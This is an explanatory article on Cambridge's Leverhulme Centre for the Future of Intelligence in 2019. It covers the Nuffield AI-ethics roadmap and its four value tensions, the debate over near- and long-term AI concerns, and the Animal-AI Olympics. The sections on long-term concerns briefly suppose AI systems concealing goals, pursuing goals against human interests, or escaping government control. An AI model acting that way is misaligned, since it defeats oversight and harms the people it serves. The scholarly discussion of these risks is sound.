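# The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2019

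## The centre and its roadmap for research on AI ethics

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), led from the University of Cambridge, studies the nature of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on society. It brings philosophers, historians and literary scholars together with computer scientists and engineers. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave £10 million to set it up, as the University of Cambridge announced in *The future of intelligence* in December 2015. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, became its director. The centre opened on 19 October 2016 with partners at the University of Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley.

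The proposal came out of an older Cambridge body, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival such as disease, war and new technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), then CSER's executive director, wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that CFI would stand alone, with ten years of funding and a wider remit than CSER, whose AI work concentrated on catastrophic risk and on machines far more intelligent than people. The two centres also run a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), on the long-term impacts of AI.

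CFI ran its research as a series of projects. There were ten when Price described them in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. CFI's own undated list groups the work into five programmes. One is AI:FAR, and the other four deal with kinds of intelligence in machines and animals, narratives and justice, trust and society, and the process of making AI.

CFI and CSER have been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity since November 2023, along with a third centre, for "human-inspired" AI. The institute still listed CFI among its centres in July 2026. *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a University of Cambridge page for donors, does not name Oxford among the centre's partners. The centre's first ten years ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the Leverhulme Trust has renewed the grant.

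### The commission from the Nuffield Foundation

In February 2019 five CFI researchers, Jess Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova, Kanta Dihal and Stephen Cave, published a roadmap for research on the ethics of AI. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds research on British social policy, had commissioned it to inform the work of the new Ada Lovelace Institute. Nuffield had put £5 million into the institute, whose founding partners included the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. The institute was to gather evidence on how data and AI affect people, bring different groups into the debate, and define good practice. *Ensuring data and AI work for people and society*, its 2018 prospectus, closely anticipates the roadmap in asking whether norms and principles can settle the rules or whether good practice forces people to think through trade-offs.

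The Nuffield Foundation originally asked for an overview, and its project page, *Overview of the major ethical issues arising from data, algorithms and AI*, promised a clear and systematic survey of the main problems. The resulting report, *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019), draws on over 100 academic papers in English from computer science, law, philosophy and other fields, along with policy documents from several continents and the most cited press articles. The team also held three workshops, each with at least twenty experts, and several smaller sessions of five to ten people. They focused on short- and medium-term issues and left the longer-term challenges of advanced AI to other groups.

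By the time the roadmap was written, there were already many overviews of AI ethics. The Asilomar principles of 2017 had several thousand signatories, a House of Lords committee had proposed five principles, and Google had published a set in June 2018. These documents broadly agreed that AI should serve the common good, should not harm people or undermine their rights, and should respect fairness, privacy and autonomy. The roadmap argued that most of the principles are too general to guide action, a criticism that came partly from people who had helped to draw up the Asilomar principles and had given evidence to the Lords committee. It accepted that a principle can work when it is specific, and gave the example of researchers who publicly promised not to help develop autonomous weapons.

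In the Nuffield Foundation's press release, *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’*, Cave, CFI's executive director, said that vague principles that conflict in practice mostly postpone the ethical debate and may draw attention away from stronger measures, such as regulation.

### What the principles left out

Whittlestone and colleagues identified three gaps. The first is conceptual. People use the same word for different problems, which need different remedies. A complaint about "transparency" may mean that a company refuses to disclose its algorithm, or that the algorithm is too complex for anyone to understand. A statistician calls a sample biased when it misrepresents the population, whereas a lawyer usually means prejudice, and a dataset can represent the population accurately and still reflect prejudice.

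Fairness is harder still, because philosophers disagree about what it is. Suppose a hospital wants an algorithm for healthcare decisions to be fair to all patients. On an egalitarian view, it should check that outcomes are equal across groups. On a "minimax" view, it should do the best it can for the worst-off group, even if the gap between groups widens or the average result falls. A third view ties fairness to free choice, so the hospital would have to decide whether smoking or obesity is a choice. Clearer definitions will not end this dispute, because a libertarian and a social democrat who define fairness differently also disagree about what justice requires. The roadmap leaves such disagreements to politics.

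The second gap is the neglect of conflicts between values, the subject of the roadmap's central part. The third is limited evidence about the technology and about what different groups want from it. People who worry about biased algorithms often assume that human decision-makers are less biased, but researchers had rarely checked systematically when that is so. People had also called for explainable AI before there was any evidence about which explanations help which people. The authors also doubted that many claims about Cambridge Analytica, the firm accused of steering voters with psychological profiles, would survive technical scrutiny.

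### Four tensions

In the roadmap, a tension is a conflict between two values that arises when a technology serves one and threatens the other. The values need not conflict in principle. For example, efficiency and privacy can coexist in many settings, but they conflict when an efficient service needs a lot of personal data.

The authors looked for tensions by starting with a list of widely held values and asking how a technology that promotes one might undermine another. They suggested looking in particular for cases where one group gains and another loses, where a short-term benefit leads to long-term harm, or where choices that benefit individuals harm them collectively. Their example of the last is a healthcare algorithm that advises individuals against vaccination. They chose four central tensions from a longer list and illustrated each with an invented case.

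| Tension | Invented case | The question if a trade-off is unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against fair and equal treatment | Courts use a score for the risk of reoffending. It is accurate on average, but among people who do not reoffend it labels black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. | When is it acceptable to use an algorithm that works worse for one group because it is more accurate overall? |
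| Personalisation against solidarity and citizenship | An insurer forecasts each customer's medical, educational and care needs and tailors its cover to them. Better-off people stop supporting public services. | How far should society restrict personalised advertising and services? |
| Better services against privacy and informational autonomy (control over one's own information) | A public hospital short of money gives a company its patients' data in return for a diagnostic algorithm. | What risks to privacy are acceptable for better screening or public health? |
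| Convenience against self-actualisation and dignity | An all-purpose assistant translates, answers scientific questions and makes art. Its users no longer practise these skills. | Which skills should always remain in human hands? |

Researchers had already written a great deal about the first and third of these. The other two were less familiar, and the argument about solidarity is the most original of the four. Welfare states pool risk. People who do not know whether they will fall ill or lose their job have a self-interested reason to pay into a common fund, but those with good prospects lose that reason if forecasts are accurate enough. This harm comes from the accuracy of the forecasts and can occur even if no one misuses data.

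The assistant in the fourth case was a thought experiment in 2019, but general-purpose AI models now do much of what the case describes. The feared loss of skill is a separate claim, for which the roadmap cites literature and film more than measurements.

### Real dilemmas and apparent ones

The roadmap sorts tensions by whether they force a sacrifice. In a true dilemma, the values themselves conflict, so anything that serves one harms the other. The classical example is Antigone, who cannot both bury her brother and obey the king. In a dilemma in practice, the conflict comes from the current state of technology or from a shortage of time and money. In a false dilemma, there is another option that people have overlooked.

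Fairness can involve a strict conflict. Whittlestone and colleagues cite machine learning results showing that an algorithm often cannot satisfy several plausible definitions of fairness at once. For example, suppose that 60 of 100 defendants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B will reoffend. Suppose also that a risk score is equally good for both groups in two respects: it identifies 80% of those who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. In group A it flags 60 people, including 12 of the 40 who would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate is 30%. In group B it flags 30 people, including 6 of the 70 who would not have reoffended, so the rate is about 9%.

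In general, if p is the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and t the share of reoffenders whom the score catches, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If v and t are the same for both groups and p differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the predictor is perfect and v is 1. Better engineering can shrink the gap, but an imperfect predictor cannot close it while v and t stay equal across the groups. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most in a bail hearing.

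The hospital case is different. The hospital says it must give up its patients' privacy to get a better diagnostic tool. Before weighing privacy against the tool, people can ask whether the company needs all the data it has requested. If no one has studied how to build the tool with less data, the dilemma may be false. The roadmap itself gives the example of a company that claims privacy must be sacrificed but has not properly examined the alternatives.

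Suppose the company does need the data. Some methods can learn from many records while protecting each one. Differential privacy, for instance, ensures that adding or removing one person's record makes little difference to the result, which limits what anyone can infer about that person. If such methods are not yet good enough for medical scans, the hospital faces a dilemma in practice. It can use the tool now and accept some loss of privacy, or wait and fund research. Waiting also has a drawback, because the tool would let doctors diagnose dangerous conditions sooner.

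Part of the problem may remain even with perfect privacy technology. In the roadmap's version, the algorithm succeeds only if the data can be reused for different purposes, which makes it hard to say in advance what those purposes will be. A patient cannot give meaningful consent to purposes that nobody can name. If the tool depends on open-ended reuse, its benefits conflict directly with the patient's control over the data. According to the roadmap, a concrete case may combine all three kinds of dilemma, and this one plausibly does.

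The boundary between the second and third kinds is blurred. The roadmap counts a dilemma as false if people could delay the technology until research catches up, but it also lists delay as one of the two ways to handle a dilemma in practice. The difference is whether the hospital really has to act now. That depends more on budgets and politics than on ethics, and the people involved will often dispute it.

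True dilemmas, and practical ones that cannot wait, require someone to choose. Governments and companies usually turn to cost-benefit analysis, which converts every gain and loss to a single scale and adds them up. Whittlestone and colleagues accept it as one input but warn against relying on it alone, because values are vague and hard to measure, the numbers can hide contested judgements, and putting a price on a good can change how people regard it. They prefer public deliberation, in which small groups of citizens work through a controversy with help from experts and moderators. The aim is a decision that the authorities can defend in public, even if it is imperfect.

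### Who sets the terms of the trade-off

One objection to an ethics of trade-offs is that it can favour whoever builds the system, because it takes for granted choices that it should examine. When a company offers a product that reduces people's privacy, the public debates whether the loss is too great. By then, the company has already decided what the product is for and who will own it.

Tim Gardam, then Nuffield's chief executive, took a similar view a month after the roadmap appeared. In *Data science and the case for ethical responsibility*, a speech to the British Computer Society, Gardam (2019) endorsed the roadmap's thesis but added that discussions of ethics soon raise questions of power. He said that consumers accept terms they do not understand and that the technology companies keep much of the relevant knowledge to themselves. He also thought the debate focused too much on how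 people use AI and too little on who makes it.

The roadmap offers a reply, since its method is to establish whether a dilemma is real before considering how to strike the balance. Its leading example of a dilemma that may not be real is one that rests on a company's unexamined claim. Public deliberation is meant to give a voice to people the company did not consult. The roadmap also welcomes research on how these technologies might look if profit and geopolitical advantage did not drive them, although it places radical political change outside its scope.

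This answers the objection in principle, but an outsider who wants to show that a dilemma is false needs to know what the system can do and what data it actually needs, and the company usually holds that information. The roadmap mentions in passing that firms and public bodies may be unwilling to disclose how they use AI, but it proposes no remedy. Without some power to compel disclosure, outsiders who try to sort the dilemmas depend on the goodwill of the organisation that has the most to lose from the exercise.

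### The research agenda

The roadmap closes with several dozen research questions under three tasks, one for each gap. The authors do not rank them.

Under the first task, concept building, researchers would map how different disciplines and cultures use the key terms and identify where one word covers several problems. The roadmap called for more translation of policy documents and research to and from English, because most of the international debate drew on Western traditions. It gave privacy as an example of what this could reveal. Western ethics tends to treat individual privacy as good in itself, while Confucian thought has traditionally paid it less attention than family privacy.

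The second task is to study the four tensions in particular sectors, look for new ones, and establish which are true dilemmas. It includes the political question of whether the people affected would accept a given way of settling a trade-off as legitimate.

The third task, gathering evidence, is the most practical part of the agenda. The roadmap gives the hypothetical example of the British health department writing guidelines on how interpretable a medical algorithm must be. To do this well, officials would need to know which models can analyse a given type of scan, how far a person can follow each model's reasoning, how much less accurate the more interpretable models are, and how much harm an error could do in that setting. A blanket rule against models that nobody can fully explain might exclude some that clearly help patients.

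The same task covers the actual effects of AI, especially on disadvantaged groups. A diagram that CFI's narratives and justice programme drew in 2018 shows why the authors thought single fixes would fall short. Biased data and a lack of diversity among developers lead to biased systems, which deepen existing injustices. Those injustices then affect who gets to tell the stories about AI and who goes on to work in the industry. Dihal pursued the racial aspects of this in the Decolonising AI project.

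The roadmap lists methods for studying public opinion, from large surveys to citizen forums in which members of the public and experts draft recommendations together over several rounds. It presents the forums as the most promising way to settle trade-offs. It also notes that any result reflects opinion only at the time, since concern about privacy could grow or fade over the following years.

### Use of the roadmap

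Nuffield, which had funded the roadmap, made the clearest early use of it. Gardam based much of his March 2019 speech on the roadmap. He repeated its argument that definitions must come before solutions and presented its tensions as problems with "no right answer, only competing values". In the press release he had said that the questions would help to shape both Nuffield's research funding and the work of the Ada Lovelace Institute.

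It is hard to establish how far they did so. Before the roadmap came out, the institute's prospectus had already raised the ambiguity of terms like fairness and privacy, the need for evidence on different groups, and the choice between principles and trade-offs. A later project on the same lines could therefore owe as much to the prospectus as to the roadmap. From 2019 to 2022, Nuffield funded *Living with data*, a study of how people experience and perceive the use of their data. This is close to what the third task called for, but the study's listing among Nuffield's projects does not credit the roadmap.

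The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* credits CFI with getting AI governance into the remit of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body. It also quotes a senior official who says that Cave "heavily shaped" that body's early programme. Its account of CFI's policy influence does not mention the roadmap.

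## Joining near-term and long-term concerns about AI

The Nuffield roadmap left the long-term challenges of advanced AI to other groups. A month before it came out, Stephen Cave, who co-wrote the roadmap, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published an article arguing that researchers were wrong to divide the subject in this way. The two-page article appeared in the first issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in January 2019. According to CSER, they wrote it by invitation.

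*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) described two seemingly separate communities. One works on immediate or imminent challenges, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, where the people involved and the stakes are fairly clear. The other works on less certain, longer-term concerns, such as AI with broad superhuman capabilities. The paper cited the 2016 AI Now report on social and economic effects for the near term, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for the long term.

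CFI had meant to cover both near-term and long-term concerns from the start. Its 2015 announcement appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The announcement listed lethal autonomous weapons as a near-term challenge, alongside the questions that machines more intelligent than people would raise.

### Presentists and futurists

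By 2019 the two communities had been arguing for several years. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that talk of an existential threat was a distraction from the sexism and racism already built into algorithms. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Some on the other side thought the risks of superhuman AI dwarfed any present problem.

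Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and asks what lies behind their views. Some futurists simply want to build machines with general intelligence. Others start from the ethical principle that all lives count equally, including future ones. Since far more people may live in the future than live now, these futurists look for whatever could change the course of civilisation, and AI is one candidate among several. Baum admits that this can seem harsh, because the same principle of equality that makes people oppose racial bias in sentencing can lead them to neglect it if its effects on the distant future are small. Most presentists want to work on real systems and regard speculation as bad science.

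Baum proposed a different division, between "societalists", who develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who care about society could work together on three things: making concern for society a norm among AI researchers, doing technical research that makes any AI system safer, and developing policy that will last. Baum advised them to emphasise near-term issues in practice, because AI researchers and officials already care about those.

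This gives the two sides a shared goal, but two societalists who agree that AI should benefit society can still disagree about whether the next grant should go to work on sentencing algorithms or superintelligence. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made the stronger claim that each side needs the other's work for its own purposes.

### What each side could gain

According to *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, people concerned with the long term should pay attention to the present because research directions, policies and collaborations that take shape now could significantly affect later outcomes. People concerned with the near term could use long-term thinkers' forecasting and contingency planning.

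The courts' risk score from the Nuffield roadmap can serve as a test of the claim about research. Suppose a court wants to know whether the score relies on something that stands in for race, such as a postcode, and researchers develop a method for inspecting the model to find out. To help with much more powerful AI, the method has to work on far larger and more complicated systems and find what matters in them, which may be a goal that the system conceals. The developers of those systems also have to use it.

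Techniques often fail to spread between AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that both fields study how to explain AI systems, but in different ways. For instance, ethics researchers ask whether people affected by an automated decision get an explanation they can act on. Safety researchers trace the computations inside a model in order to monitor and control it, and few ethics researchers have adopted these more specialised methods.

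Policy carries over more easily from the near term to the long term. If a law gives auditors access to the court's software, both the law and the auditors' experience will still be useful when the software is more capable. Baum had similarly argued that work on near-term policy brings people who understand AI into government, and that rules written in general terms can outlast a particular technology. Some technical work does serve both purposes. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper on preventing unintended harm from AI systems. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer that the problems matter in both the near and long term.

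The University of Cambridge's undated essay *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* supports the other half of the argument, that near-term researchers need forecasts. Racial bias in parole algorithms and the misuse of hospital data became widely recognised problems only after public scandals, and such damage gets harder to repair as AI spreads into more important areas of society. But early forecasts are unreliable. The Collingridge dilemma is that people cannot predict the effects of a new technology, and once they can see the effects it is often too late to change them. The essay therefore recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead, where current research trends still offer some guidance.

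### Four differences under one name

Jess Whittlestone of CFI, the roadmap's lead author, and Carina Prunkl of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were among the paper's first critics. They supported its call for cooperation but thought that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" were part of the problem. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone 2020), they argued that the terms conflate four separate differences, each a matter of degree.

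| Dimension | What people call "near-term" | What people call "long-term" |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects much further in the future |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems | Uncertain, speculative problems |
| Extremity | Effects of any size | Mainly very large effects |

Definitions of near-term and long-term issues often mix different criteria. One author defined near-term issues as those that society faces today and long-term issues as those that arise with much more advanced AI, so the first definition is based on time and the second on capability. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh mixed time with certainty.

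One problem with dividing concerns about AI into near-term and long-term is that people misread each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume superhuman AI was near. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it is to work on the problem now.

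The division between near-term and long-term camps also leads to neglect of questions that fit neither. For example, an algorithm already in use might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations. Each camp can leave this problem to the other because the algorithm's capabilities are near-term but its impact is long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research in this area.

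Their criticism applies more to the paper's terms than to its conclusion. The claim that present choices could have lasting effects already concerns both current technology and distant impacts. But a researcher who follows their advice has to state which difference is at issue, and some of the differences are moral. Someone who believes in helping the worst-off people alive today may accept every forecast about superhuman AI and still choose to work on discrimination.

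### Agreeing without the same reasons

Even if such disagreements persist, the two communities might still agree on what to do. In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) took up Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's call with an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement". People make one when they agree on a decision or a rule without agreeing on why it is right. For example, two judges may both rule that a police search was unlawful, one because they value privacy in itself and the other because they distrust the police. Legal scholars have used the idea to explain how states with very different philosophies could endorse the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

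The method suits cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas thought that AI policy met both conditions, and they suggested several areas for agreement, including limits on disinformation. Near-term researchers want these limits because disinformation harms democracies now, while long-term researchers may support them because a society that cannot establish basic facts will deal badly with later dangers. Stix and Maas also suggested rules for military AI and norms about publishing research that others could misuse.

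They used historical examples to argue for unity. Physicists and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete goals, won over officials, and prepared the way for the 1972 treaty. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003 and left behind a caricature of their field. The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on a few cases that differed in many ways besides unity.

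Stix and Maas also described how such an agreement can fail. It may break down when the technology changes, because no one has worked out how far it extends. It may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And if the parties agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", they add another vague principle to the lists the Nuffield roadmap criticised.

Emphasizing the problems that near-term and long-term concerns share can obscure the ones they do not. For example, automation may put people out of work, and a superintelligent system may pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Both problems involve powerful AI, but a guaranteed income would address only the first. People who think of long-term risks as larger versions of present harms may overlook dangers that have no present counterpart.

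Joining near-term and long-term concerns can also obscure the differences between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the lack of any means to challenge an automated decision concerns AI ethics almost exclusively, while AI systems that improve themselves are almost exclusively a concern of AI safety. They favour cooperation on particular problems but warn that it must not turn real differences of value into "false consensus". This is compatible with Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper, which claimed only that the two sets of concerns have many connections. But it is a reason not to cite that paper as evidence that money spent on one set of problems will take care of the other.

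### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Crawford's 2016 complaint is partly a factual claim, so evidence can bear on it. An article for the Future of Life Institute (2018) argued that the two kinds of work did not compete much, because funding for both was growing and they attracted different people. For example, it argued that someone who cares mainly about social justice was unlikely to have worked on superintelligence anyway. It conceded that the two might compete for media attention.

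The argument became much louder in 2023, after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute and a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Sætra and Danaher (2023) listed Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Deb Raji among the many critics. A *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, points out that the subject had by then reached the White House and Downing Street.

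In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

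The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate risks | Effect in an earlier experiment | Effect in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
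| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 is clearly significant after correction for the many tests. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

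This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or job losses. It is less relevant to Crawford's complaint, which was about millions of dollars and many conferences. Participants can rate every risk highly, but funders with fixed budgets and ministers with limited time have to choose between risks, and Hoes and Gilardi did not measure those choices.

Campaigners have begun to doubt the extinction message for a different reason. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that the message had not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about closer harms, such as threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. This fits Baum's advice to lead with the near term.

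### The divide in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now more often describe the division as one between AI ethics and AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds that the two fields still work separately, and attributes this to safety researchers treating alignment, the effort to make AI do what people want, as a problem of control and ethicists treating it as a problem of justice. This supports Prunkl and Whittlestone's view that timing was never the main issue, as does the fact that the disagreement has persisted while AI has advanced a great deal since 2019.

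Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured the gap between AI ethics and AI safety in 3,555 papers, collected up to July 2025 and divided almost equally between the fields. A language model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two sets of concerns, and the researchers themselves checked 272 of the scores. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 mentioned both sets of concerns without much engagement, 59 connected them substantively, and 32 attacked the other field's position. Only 1.5% of ethics papers contained such attacks, but this was over four times the share of safety papers.

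The 95.4% figure probably overstates the separation between the two fields, because it includes papers that may have no reason to discuss the other field, such as those on a narrow technical fault. Nearly a third of the 59 connecting papers dealt with moral reasoning, often with the question of whose values an AI system should follow. None dealt with robustness against attack, a subject of about a fifth of the disengaged papers. The fields therefore engage with each other on values, but hardly at all on engineering, where a shared method would be most useful.

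### AI: Futures and Responsibility

Ó hÉigeartaigh directs AI:FAR, so he can act on the paper's argument. The University of Cambridge profile *Sean O hEigeartaigh* describes him as CSER's founding executive director and a cofounder of CFI. Neither the profile nor the programme's website gives a starting date for AI:FAR, so it is uncertain whether it began in 2019.

The programme studies how AI could affect society in extreme or long-lasting ways, looks for measures that would help across a range of possible futures, and works with governments and companies to put them into practice. The range matters because a measure that helps only if superhuman AI arrives would be hard to justify to anyone who doubts it will.

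Several of its publications don't fit neatly into either the near-term or the long-term camp. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and two colleagues wrote an article, which AI: Futures and Responsibility includes in its *Research themes*, about the ethical problems of rapidly expanding the use of AI in a crisis. The programme's *Futures and foresight* list includes a 2022 survey of AI's potential long-term impacts by Sam Clarke and Whittlestone, which covers the area that Prunkl and Whittlestone had called neglected. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also on the list, is about anticipating how AI systems will behave, which is useful both to a hospital buying software today and to a government worried about losing control of a future system. The list also includes a 2024 study that used simulation games to explore how a race to develop AI might unfold.

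The programme has since narrowed its scope and now describes its work as "heavily focused" on powerful general-purpose AI and the organisations that develop it. In 2019 this would have looked like a shift towards long-term concerns, but such systems are now in everyday use, and evaluating them is also a near-term concern.

The paper claims that collaborations formed now could affect later outcomes, and cooperation with China is the clearest example. According to his 2025 profile for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh leads several projects on AI governance with leading researchers in China and elsewhere, and co-chairs the international governance programme of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. If the two countries' governments ever need to agree on limits to dangerous systems, researchers who already know each other could help. No public evidence yet shows that these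 contacts have changed a policy, and it is unclear what the programme did in 2026.

Within Cambridge, work on near-term and long-term concerns is only partly joined. AI:FAR pursues the long-term side of the paper's argument, asking what can be done now to improve later outcomes. Research on gender, race and justice belongs mainly to a different CFI programme, on narratives and justice. At least one project, the Global Politics of AI, belongs to both. Kerry McInerney and Haydn Belfield chair it together, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Eleanor Drage*. Most of the work is still divided between two teams, which are housed together and can easily meet but are not obliged to use each other's results.

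## The Animal-AI Olympics

Members of another CFI programme, on kinds of intelligence in machines and animals, study what a given AI system can do, which is a more basic question than AI:FAR's. In 2019 they ran a competition to test this. Teams trained agents, programs that act in a simulated world, to look for food in a small 3D arena. The organisers then gave the agents hundreds of tests, most of them adapted from experiments on animals.

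Six CFI researchers designed the tests. Matthew Crosby, Benjamin Beyret and Murray Shanahan worked at Imperial College London, and José Hernández-Orallo at the Universitat Politècnica de València. At Cambridge, Lucy Cheke worked in psychology and Marta Halina in the philosophy of science.

### Why the organisers borrowed from animal research

By 2019 AI systems could beat the best human players at chess, Go and the video game StarCraft II, but only after long practice at each game. Crosby, Beyret and Halina pointed out in *The Animal AI Olympics* (2019) that AlphaZero, which plays several board games at a superhuman level, needs extensive retraining before it can play a new one. Most animals, by contrast, can act sensibly in a place they have never seen.

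Practice also makes a high score hard to interpret. Comparative cognition, the experimental study of mental abilities across animal species, has struggled with this problem for over a century. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, but whose owner was unconsciously giving him cues. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) compare Hans to image-recognition networks that name objects very accurately but can fail after changes too small for a person to notice. These networks rely mostly on textures and other surface features.

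*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes how animal researchers avoid crediting an animal with an ability it lacks. Researchers remove cues, such as the smell of food in a maze, that would let the animal succeed without that ability. They test the same ability with several different set-ups. They also commonly count only an animal's first experience of a task, because an animal that has practised may just be repeating movements that worked before.

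In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why first attempts matter for AI too. They trained one agent on 2 × 2 mazes and another in arenas with randomly placed walls. The first agent then solved 99% of 2 × 2 mazes, 78% of 3 × 3 mazes and 41% of circular ones. The second solved 64%, 70% and 39%. The first agent's large lead on 2 × 2 mazes almost disappeared on circular ones, so testing only on 2 × 2 mazes would have exaggerated how much better it was at finding its way.

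The organisers therefore kept the tests secret until the competition was over. Participants could download the arena and build any training course they liked from its objects, but they knew little about what the tests would contain. When they submitted an agent to the organisers' server, they learned only how many tests it had passed. The same trained agent had to take every test, whereas many AI benchmarks let developers retrain for each task.

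### The arena and the detour task

The arena is a square, 40 units on each side, with a wooden fence around it. The agent is a ball one unit across. It receives coloured pixels from a forward-facing camera, along with its own speed. It can move forwards and backwards and turn left and right. It cannot jump or grasp, but it can climb ramps and push boxes by running into them.

Food comes as green and yellow balls. A green ball earns points and ends the test, while a yellow one earns points and normally lets the test continue, so an agent that can reach both should take the yellow first. Touching a red ball or a red patch of floor loses points and ends the test. The agent also loses points for as long as it stays on an orange patch. The score falls slightly with every step, which rewards speed. An agent passes if its final score is above a threshold, which it can usually reach by collecting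 as much food as the layout allows within the time limit.

The organisers had to find substitutes for some laboratory methods. An experimenter can stop a trial once an animal has chosen one of two bowls, but nobody could step in during a simulated test, so the organisers placed the agent on a raised blue platform. It could drop off either side to reach the food there, but could not climb back up to try the other.

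In a detour task, the experimenter puts food behind a barrier, or inside a transparent tube whose open ends face away from the animal. The animal has to resist heading straight for the food and take a longer route that at first leads away from it. Researchers have tested dingoes and other species on such tasks. A simple version in the arena might have a green ball straight ahead of the agent, behind a transparent wall. The agent would have to turn away from the ball, follow the wall to its end, and go around it to reach the ball.

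The organisers hand-coded a simple agent as a baseline. It adds up the food-coloured pixels in the left and right halves of the picture and steers towards the food, and it avoids red in the same way. It scored 0% on detours. When the ball is visible through the wall, this rule sends the agent straight into the wall and keeps it there until time runs out, since it would turn the agent back towards the ball if it slid sideways.

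### The competition and its winner

Crosby, Beyret and Halina first planned 100 tasks in ten categories. By the end of the competition there were 300, each in three slight variants, and these 900 tests make up the Animal-AI Testbed. The organisers planned to accept entries from June to November 2019 and to announce the results in December at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

GoodAI, an AI company and a partner in the competition, announced the release of the training arena on 1 May. According to GoodAI's *Animal-AI Olympics, training environment released!* (2019), the prize pool had recently tripled to $30,000. Amazon's cloud business and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* contributed to the increase. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative offered a separate $4,000 for the most biologically plausible entry.

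Sixty teams worked on their agents over four months. Most used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward.

Denys Makoviichuk, who competed under the name Trrrrr, won with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO lets an agent act for a while, then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. Makoviichuk's agent used an image network to summarise each camera picture, and a memory layer to combine that summary with information from earlier moments. Memory matters in this arena because the camera points forwards and food often goes out of sight.

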